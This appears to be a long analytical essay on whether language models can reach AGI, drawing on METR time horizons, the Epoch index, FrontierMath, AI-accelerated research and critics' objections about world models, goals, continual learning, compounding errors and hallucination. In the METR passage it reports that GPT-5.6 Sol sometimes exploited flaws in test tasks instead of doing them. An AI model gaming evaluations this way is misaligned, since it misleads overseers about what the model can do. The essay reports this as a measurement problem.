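METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same task six times. After repeating this for many tasks, it fits a curve to the agent's results, which amounts to

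$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the agent should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

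METR (2026) published all but the last of these estimates in January:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
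| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

(In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made some recent values too high, by up to 20%.)

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years is about eight doublings. METR estimates that the doubling time has been 131 days since 2023, compared with about seven months for the period since 2019.

Independent checks support the trend more strongly than they support the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

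Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much difficulty they add. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fell between 2 and 30 minutes, so the early rise in the horizon overstates how much the models improved.

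METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and it no longer has enough. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tasks instead of doing them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

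Even a reliable 16-hour horizon would be weak evidence of general intelligence by itself, because METR's tasks come mainly from software. Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, but according to the METR note, they are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

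### A broader index and harder mathematics

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tasks by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the scores so that the difference between them predicts the model's result on that benchmark. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, although a point on the scale, unlike an hour of work, has no natural meaning.

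The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and Epoch AI's later page on GPT-6 Astra. The rate was about 10 points a year up to GPT-5 and 16 points a year after it, so progress on benchmarks has not stalled. But the index can't separate the effect of larger models from that of reinforcement learning or tools, so it is better evidence that progress is continuing than that larger models are causing it.

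Scores have risen most steeply in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

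The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Even if errors had made about 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model could still have scored nearly 60%, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

This result is strong evidence against the prediction that language models would fail at difficult new problems. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, since a program can check the answers.

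### Work without an answer key

The METR note describes a related difficulty in designing benchmarks. If a program can mark a task, developers can also train models on similar tasks. To avoid overestimating what models can do in the real world, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than developers build for training, which is hard.

METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer tasks and include some that no program can mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the results. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff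 considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and human researchers also have papers rejected. Still, the agents could carry out the experiments, which is where most critics a few years ago would have expected them to fail.

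Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. He finds that the tasks models complete in real research are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than in the forecasts he examines. He concedes that he has little data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures.

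Naam's comparison is a good reason not to infer from a model's time horizon that it can do a person's job, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee could do in two hours, rather than what someone who already knows the project could do.

A central uncertainty in the case for language models is therefore how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. So far, they seem to carry over partly and with a delay.

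### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Language models could also lead to AGI without becoming AGI themselves. If they can do much of the work of AI research, they might help people find whatever is missing, even if that is a completely different design.

Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace of research. METR then investigated the company, with access to unreleased models and interviews with employees, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times their previous rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Eric Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that this rate refers to an index Anthropic builds from several tests. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the rate has doubled, but that doesn't mean each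 team works twice as fast.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion that AI's contribution to AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration in that research. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing better AI systems.) METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the main cause. Methods, data and organisation may have improved at the same time, and these causes are harder to rule out. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

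The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including some at METR, and Mowshowitz says many of them now expect AGI sooner. It also conflicts with Anthropic's earlier finding, although the confidence interval still includes an increase of only one half. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because the acceleration is much less visible without the unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

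Faster progress on an index brings AGI closer only if the index keeps measuring the abilities AGI needs. METR's November results suggest that models are weakest at judging which research is worth doing, and people may have to keep making that judgement however fast the models write code.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers think the debate over whether language models can lead to general intelligence is out of date because current models already have it. They include Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work on philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science and published an essay with this conclusion in *Nature* in February 2026. In Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

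Chen and his co-authors argue that a machine can be generally intelligent without being perfect, mastering every field or regularly making revolutionary discoveries, since no person meets those standards. It also needn't work like a brain. They set out three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a Turing test at the University of California San Diego in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The next level requires expert performance in several fields, such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human has made. Chen and his co-authors think that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we require less than this of a person.

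One argument for general intelligence in language models treats a machine's behaviour as evidence of understanding, just as we treat other people's. We don't look inside people's heads to check that they understand, but infer it from what they say and do, according to a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* In the comments there, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that we know more about other people than their behaviour. He argues that a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should stop trusting her glance if she learns that many people are making imitation fruit. Likewise, how a language model came about is part of the evidence of whether it understands.

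*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of the reply that Walter Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*. They argue that AGI has always meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and his co-authors have weakened the term by relying on benchmarks. They compare language models to pigeons that psychologists trained in the 1960s to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could then do this with new photographs, which was real generalisation, but nobody concluded that they could reason.

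Part of this dispute is factual. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors claim that models that do well on tests get much worse when conditions change modestly. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even without information they should have needed, yet became unstable after small changes. They also cite an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently. Researchers can repeat tests like these on each new model, and a good enough model would refute the claim.

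Their economic evidence is weaker. It includes 2023 studies of which jobs AI could do, and a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The forecast doesn't measure AI's actual effect, and the studies cover models from before reasoning models and agents. Companies may also be slow to use a capable system.

On other points, the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about AGI. Chen and his co-authors accept that models state falsehoods and don't set their own goals, but they reply that people also have false memories, and that an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors require reliability and want to know what process produces an answer. The models' lack of long-term memory raises the same issue. One commenter on Daily Nous compares language models to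 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who form hardly any new memories. We don't usually say that these patients lack general intelligence, but they couldn't do most jobs.

The history does not fully support either side. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the reward an agent earns, not how the agent earns it. The formula therefore supports Quattrociocchi's demand for breadth but not his demand for the right mechanism. Chen and his co-authors begin with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. A bright teenager has general intelligence, but no company would say it had built AGI if its system could do only what one bright teenager can.

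Business leaders use the term even more loosely. According to R&D World, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI already exists, meaning an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

### Are today's systems still language models?

Brockman's "text models" also produce speech and images. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI builds these features on the same GPT architecture, whereas its video model, Sora, belonged to a separate line of research. He is betting on a family of networks with a shared design rather than on text-only systems.

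If a language model is a network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further, it is still a language model after reinforcement learning, which adjusts the same parameters that pretraining set. Tools and most forms of memory belong to the harness instead. When an agent writes itself a note and reads it the next day, the model's parameters don't change.

Where people draw this line affects who seems to have been right. Somebody who predicted in 2022 that scaling up pretraining would never be enough can point out that companies have since added reinforcement learning, search and code runners, and that much of the recent progress depends on them. The prediction that no system based on predicting text could solve new research problems in mathematics sounded very similar at the time, but it was wrong.

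Both sides can also make their claims impossible to refute. If every product that contains a language model counts as one, hardly any route to AGI would show that Brockman was mistaken. If critics credit each success to whatever developers added last, no success can count against them either. A more useful test is to remove a part and see what happens. Without its tools, Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse on Vals AI's legal research questions. But the tools alone would have answered none of them, so it makes little sense to credit the results to one part alone.

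Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the additions are the more promising route. They think that one model trained on everything must compromise between conflicting tasks, and that a system of specialised agents can avoid this. Under their assumptions, the two kinds of system compare as follows:

$$\frac{\text{error of the agent system}}{\text{error of the single model}} \approx K \, N^{\frac{1}{D}-\frac{1}{d}}$$

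N is the number of training examples, K is the number of specialists, D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem (roughly, how many things can vary independently), and d is the number of dimensions of the most complex single task. With a million examples, five specialists, D = 10 and d = 2, the agent system makes about 2% as many errors as the single model.

The formula assumes that the system always sends a task to the right specialist, and that the single model can't use the way the problem divides into parts. A large network can probably learn much of that division from its training data, so the real advantage is likely to be smaller. The products that Liao and colleagues give as early examples, including Codex and Claude Code, also run on language models. If Liao and colleagues are right, scaling a single model is the wrong plan, but somebody could still build an AGI out of language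 models.

### What do experts expect?

The most quoted survey on whether current approaches will lead to AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its panel on the future of AI research, which reported in March 2025, asked 475 people, most of them academics, how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

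The survey question didn't mention language models, though people often cite the result as a verdict on them. "Scaling up" is also a narrow proposal. Someone who expects AGI from language models plus one new idea, such as a better memory, could reasonably answer "very unlikely", and so could someone who thinks the whole approach is a dead end. The surveyed researchers widely doubted the scaling view in early 2025, but their views may have changed since GPT-6 Astra.

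*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers when AGI will arrive but not how. Its expert panel answered in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predictions. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law.

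These dates seem hard to reconcile with Brockman's "couple of years". Some of the difference comes from his definition, which allows for an uneven system. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A late date doesn't imply that language models are the wrong path, and a panel member who gave an early date might expect a different design to replace them.

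Forecast dates have generally moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median survey forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. Asking about the same definition in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Forecasts based on the same measurements also give very different dates. METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubled every six or seven months, gave a horizon of one working month in 2030. If the horizon instead doubles every four months, starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach one working month around the middle of 2027. According to the METR note, a true AGI should have no upper limit on its horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential, but nobody has much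 data on when. In a well-known forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about that speed-up moves the date of the first AI that could replace human programmers from 2028 to 2050.

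## What do critics say language models lack, and how have the objections fared?

Critics can accept that language models will keep improving on benchmarks and still reject Brockman's bet, because they think general intelligence needs something these models lack. Some of their objections apply to any network that learns by predicting text. Others apply only to how companies now train and release models, so a company could answer them without giving up language models.

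### Is text enough?

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that language models aren't even as smart as dogs. According to ZDNET's *LLMs aren't even as smart as dogs, says Meta's AI chief scientist*, he argued that they can't understand or interact with reality because they learn only from language, and that most human knowledge has little to do with language.

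The dog in the law exam analogy stands for a system that passes exams without understanding. The dog in LeCun's comparison, by contrast, understands more than a chatbot, because it has learned from living in the world what happens when it jumps, pulls or drops something.

He calls the missing ability a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next, especially after an action. Meta made the same point when it released V-JEPA, a system based on his ideas: an infant or a cat can knock a few things off a table and learn to expect the next one to fall, without reading thousands of books.

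In his talks LeCun also compares the data a child takes in through the eyes with the text a large language model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the model's training text.

The comparison shows how much a child takes in besides language, but not that general intelligence depends on it. People born blind receive none of this visual data and are no less intelligent. But they still have touch, hearing and movement, so their case doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

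LeCun's argument holds in principle as an objection to training on text alone, but developers have partly answered it by training leading models on images too. Claude Fable 5.2 also beat most purpose-built systems at controlling a simulated robot, possibly after practice on other robot tasks. LeCun still thinks language models are a dead end, and Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he said so again at a conference in July 2026. His deeper disagreement with the language model companies is about what a network should learn to predict.

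### LeCun's alternative

Suppose a camera films a cup sliding towards the edge of a table while a curtain moves in the background. A network that generates the next frame must predict every pixel, including the curtain's folds, which nobody could predict. i-SCOOP's *AMI Labs is betting on world models* explains that such a network can waste most of its capacity on details that don't matter.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next frame instead. An encoder E turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor P takes the embedding of the current frame x and an action a, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. Training reduces the distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one:

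$$\text{loss} = \lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can lower this loss by leaving the curtain out of its summary and keeping the position of the cup. It can also lower the loss by giving every frame the same embedding. The predictor is then always right, but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

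LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, prevents collapse with just one extra loss term, which forces the embeddings to spread out. To plan, it predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and picks one that ends close to the goal. French Tech Journal reports that it has only about 15 million parameters and plans 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained models.

The most impressive result for this approach is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025), in which Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a network on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The network could then make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had never trained. This is evidence that a network can learn useful physics by watching, but nobody has shown that a JEPA can draft a contract or follow an argument, so it is not evidence about general intelligence.

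LeCun's new company has added little so far. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* says he launched AMI Labs in Paris in January 2026 to build world models for drones, robotaxis and other machines. In September, co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and he gave no product plans or dates, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. LeWorldModel isn't clearly the company's own work, because LeCun's co-authors came from Meta and Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

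Other developers of world models don't share his objection to generating pixels. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that trains on text, images, video and 3D scenes and generates what comes next. The model uses a transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and the company says it improves steadily with more computing power. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November, takes a middle course by predicting changes in an internal summary and then turning the summary back into video, so people can compare the prediction with what happens. Its chief developer, Eric Xing, says in WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) that written knowledge is valuable but can't teach practical skills, just as nobody learns to swim from theory.

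Xing's point is persuasive for swimming but weaker for law, because a lawyer needs to know how clients, judges and insurers behave, and people have written a great deal about that. The objection is also less damaging under definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks, though a model of physical cause and effect would still help in a dispute about a leaking roof.

### Does imitation give a model a goal?

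Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, objects to learning by imitation. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that predicting trillions of words requires a model of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen.

He argues that a system can learn from experience only if it can tell whether it acted well. That requires a goal, because without one no action is better than another. Text supplies examples of what people said but no goal, so a model trained on it has no standard for judging its own words. He also argues that the model doesn't predict how the world will respond to what it says, so it can't learn from the difference between its prediction and what happens.

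Suppose a model drafts the café owner's letter to her builder, and the builder angrily withdraws his offer. Sutton thinks an intelligent agent would have expected a particular reply, noticed that the builder's was different, and changed how it writes to builders, whereas the language model's parameters stay the same whatever the builder does.

Patel answered that a model will predict the reply if asked. He added that models already change course within a task, for instance when one writes that its approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and starts again. Sutton responded that a model can state a prediction but won't change when the result is unexpected.

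Sutton's account of pretraining seems too narrow to me. The training text includes letters followed by their replies, so a model does learn what tends to happen after someone sends an angry letter. But it learns this from other people's actions, and can't find out what would have happened if the letter had been different.

A theoretical doubt about pretraining has also proved wrong before. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalls that people there once suspected that predicting text would never produce intelligence, because the important parts contribute so little to the loss that noise would hide them. He says it worked anyway. His remarks come from a September 2026 discussion, which 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports in Chinese.

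Reinforcement learning after pretraining gives a model a goal, as Patel pointed out. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case because a computer can work out the consequences of each step. In the rest of the world, a system has to discover the consequences by acting. His objection is therefore strongest against pretraining alone. Its force against current models depends on how many useful goals developers can turn into rewards.

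In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computing power keep outperforming AI methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then add experience, but that in practice they become attached to the knowledge and fall behind. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger without them.

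But Go is a poor guide to law. AlphaZero had the exact rules and could play itself millions of times, while no lawyer can try a million versions of a negotiation. Sutton himself makes a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), saying that planning is easier in games because the program already has the rules for how the moves work.

He also told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He and LeCun both think that animals have the harder part of intelligence and that language adds comparatively little. If they are right, a dog is a better starting point for a lawyer than the analogy assumes, although neither has shown how to build legal reasoning on animal intelligence.

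### Why a model stops learning after its release

A company trains a model, tests it, and then releases a fixed copy to all its customers. The copy can use the text it is given, including the current conversation and notes from earlier ones, but its parameters, or weights, don't change. Continual learning would let a model make lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier skills.

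Companies freeze the weights partly for safety. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests on the original model might no longer be valid once its weights changed.

Another reason, a technical one, is what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so adjusting them for a new lesson can damage what it learned from an old one. For example, a toy network might have two weights, one for each feature, and output the sum of the weights whose features are present. In the first lesson, both features are present and the right answer is 1. Training from zero brings each weight to 0.5. In the second lesson, only the first feature is present and the right answer is 0, so training lowers the first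 weight to 0 and leaves the second at 0.5. The network now outputs 0.5 for the first lesson instead of 1.

Weights of 0 and 1 would have been right for both lessons, so the network had enough capacity to learn both. It forgot the first lesson because training on the second did nothing to preserve it. Training on a mixture of the two would have found the right weights, and developers do this on a large scale when they blend old data with new.

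Other remedies avoid changing the main weights. Developers can add a small set of trainable weights for a particular job, let the model search stored documents, or give it more text at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects scaling such systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

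Patel is less optimistic about these substitutes. According to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he argued in 2025 that large companies underuse language models because it is hard to get normal human labour out of them, not because managers are old-fashioned. An employee becomes useful over months, as she learns what her clients like and which mistakes to avoid. Much of that is hard to write down, so a file of notes is a poor replacement.

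Sutton explains the need for such learning with what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any mind that nobody can teach a system everything in advance, so the system must keep learning about the part of the world it encounters. For example, no training data will include the café owner's builder. But a model can read about him in the file, so while the hypothesis implies that a system must take in new information after its release, it doesn't imply that the system must store that information in its weights.

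### Can developers cure forgetting?

Sutton told Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His cure has two parts. Each weight gets its own learning rate, which the network also learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The network also keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network that trains for a long time loses the variety it started with and becomes worse at learning. Sutton and his colleagues published an algorithm for the second part, continual backpropagation, in *Nature* in 2024.

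Javed said the method could work for large language models, but developers would have to train a new model with it from scratch. If he is right, the lack of continual learning is a fault of current training methods rather than of language models themselves. Nobody has yet tested the method at that scale, though he and Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas and hope to show results within a couple of years.

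Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. The test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less.

Some commercial models already learn from use in a limited way. About every five hours, the programming company Cursor trains its Composer model on data collected from many users, and it releases the new version only if scores on internal tests have improved. Javed counts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because it teaches one shared model what thousands of people want and can't teach it one person's preferences.

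Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said that when developers try to do this for a single business, a model trained on examples starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. He said reinforcement learning preserves more because it changes the weights less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, said that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, and that this is why companies still train new base models.

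O'Neill, Millidge and Schulman, who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expect companies to update models ever more often, from every few months to every week, every day and finally every hour. They would regard continual learning as solved at that point. In the same discussion they also gave forecasts, counted in years from September 2026:

| | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
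| AI that can do a month-long office project remotely | about 1, for some kinds of work | 3 | 1 with good software interfaces, 2 through a browser |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 2 | 2 | 5 to 10 |
| AI beats top experts at all computer-based thinking | 3 to 4 | about 5, later in neglected fields | 5 to 10 |

O'Neill doubts that researchers will soon become ten times as productive, because he thinks the bottleneck is his own ability to absorb information and choose the best experiments. He expects AI to need 5 to 10 years to beat top experts, because many jobs require continual learning and combining very long records, and he considers current systems weak at both. All three work for companies that train AI models, which gives them reasons to be hopeful, but they also know the problem first-hand, and none of them thinks it is fatal.

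Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a month of the year left, nobody has publicly done so. In late November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models still lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't work as his video editor.

### How much text does a child need?

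Toddlers start to speak in sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, according to Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 35,000 to 105,000 times as many. Frank says GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, produces nonsense if it trains on just 30 million words.

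In this comparison, the child has the advantage of also seeing, touching and talking to people, but Chinchilla learned far more than a toddler's language, including some contract law. GPT-2 is also a poor choice for showing what networks can do with little text. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train the best model on at most 100 million words, about what a child hears by early adolescence. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the competition's tests, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those tests covered grammar and language understanding, so the result doesn't mean that 100 million words are enough to learn law.

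The BabyLM result suggests that much of the inefficiency comes from the training method. Companies have had little reason to use less text while more was available. But children learn language from less text than the winning entries used, so a large gap remains even on the task where small models do best.

Inefficient learning need not prevent AGI. A company pays to train a model once and can then copy it as often as it likes, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. The inefficiency is a more serious problem where little data exists, such as in a new field of law or a firm's unwritten habits. A model can learn from a few examples in its prompt, but it doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone.

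Reinforcement learning can be inefficient in a different way, because an agent may work for hours on a task and learn only whether it was right or wrong, which is at most one bit of information. When Patel asked Sutton whether rewards could teach anyone a whole job, Sutton replied that people learn from everything they sense and that the reward is only a small part of that. Millidge sees an advantage in the single bit because it concerns only what matters, whereas imitation also trains a model to match irrelevant words.

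Patel said in November that people still master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI. This is no longer true of the small games in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human. It may still be true of longer games, where players have to remember what they learned days earlier.

### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models can't be reliable because they write one token at a time. Suppose each step has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that no answer ever gets back. The probability that an answer of n steps is correct is then

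$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this, so his argument is an objection in principle to any system that generates text this way.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that each step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that no error can be undone. The last assumption fails most clearly. A reasoning model can write a wrong line, notice the contradiction and return to the point where it went wrong. An agent can run its program, read the error message and correct the code. If the model catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes without making new ones, the rate of lasting errors falls to e(1 − c):

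| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

DeepSeek's model learned to check its work through reward alone, with no redesign of the network. The growth in time horizons is further evidence against LeCun's conclusion. If a constant rate of lasting errors set each model's horizon, the rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would mean that this rate had fallen by a factor of about 270, which LeCun's argument gave no reason to expect.

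Self-correction has not removed the problem, though. As the table shows, a model must make lasting errors at a tenth of the rate to have the same chance of success on a task ten times as long. It also has to recognise a mistake before it can repair it, which is easier when a program crashes than when a letter offends the other side. Schulman said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that progress gets stuck where models have poor judgement or "can't check themselves well enough". He also said that people call each new model AGI and then find after a month or so that it seems dumb. So LeCun was wrong to call the defect unfixable, but long tasks without clear feedback remain difficult for the reason he gave.

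### Why models still invent facts

Hallucinations are often single errors rather than the result of a long chain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and Ofir Nachum of OpenAI and two colleagues, explains where hallucinations come from and why they persist.

Their account of pretraining compares writing statements with judging them. Anyone can use a language model to judge statements, by accepting only those to which it gives a high probability. A model that seldom wrote falsehoods would therefore be good at telling true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of errors in writing is at least about twice the rate of errors in judging, apart from some correction terms. For arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, no pattern separates the true date from a plausible false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once,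 a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. Citations of obscure court decisions are similarly arbitrary, which helps to explain why models have invented so many.

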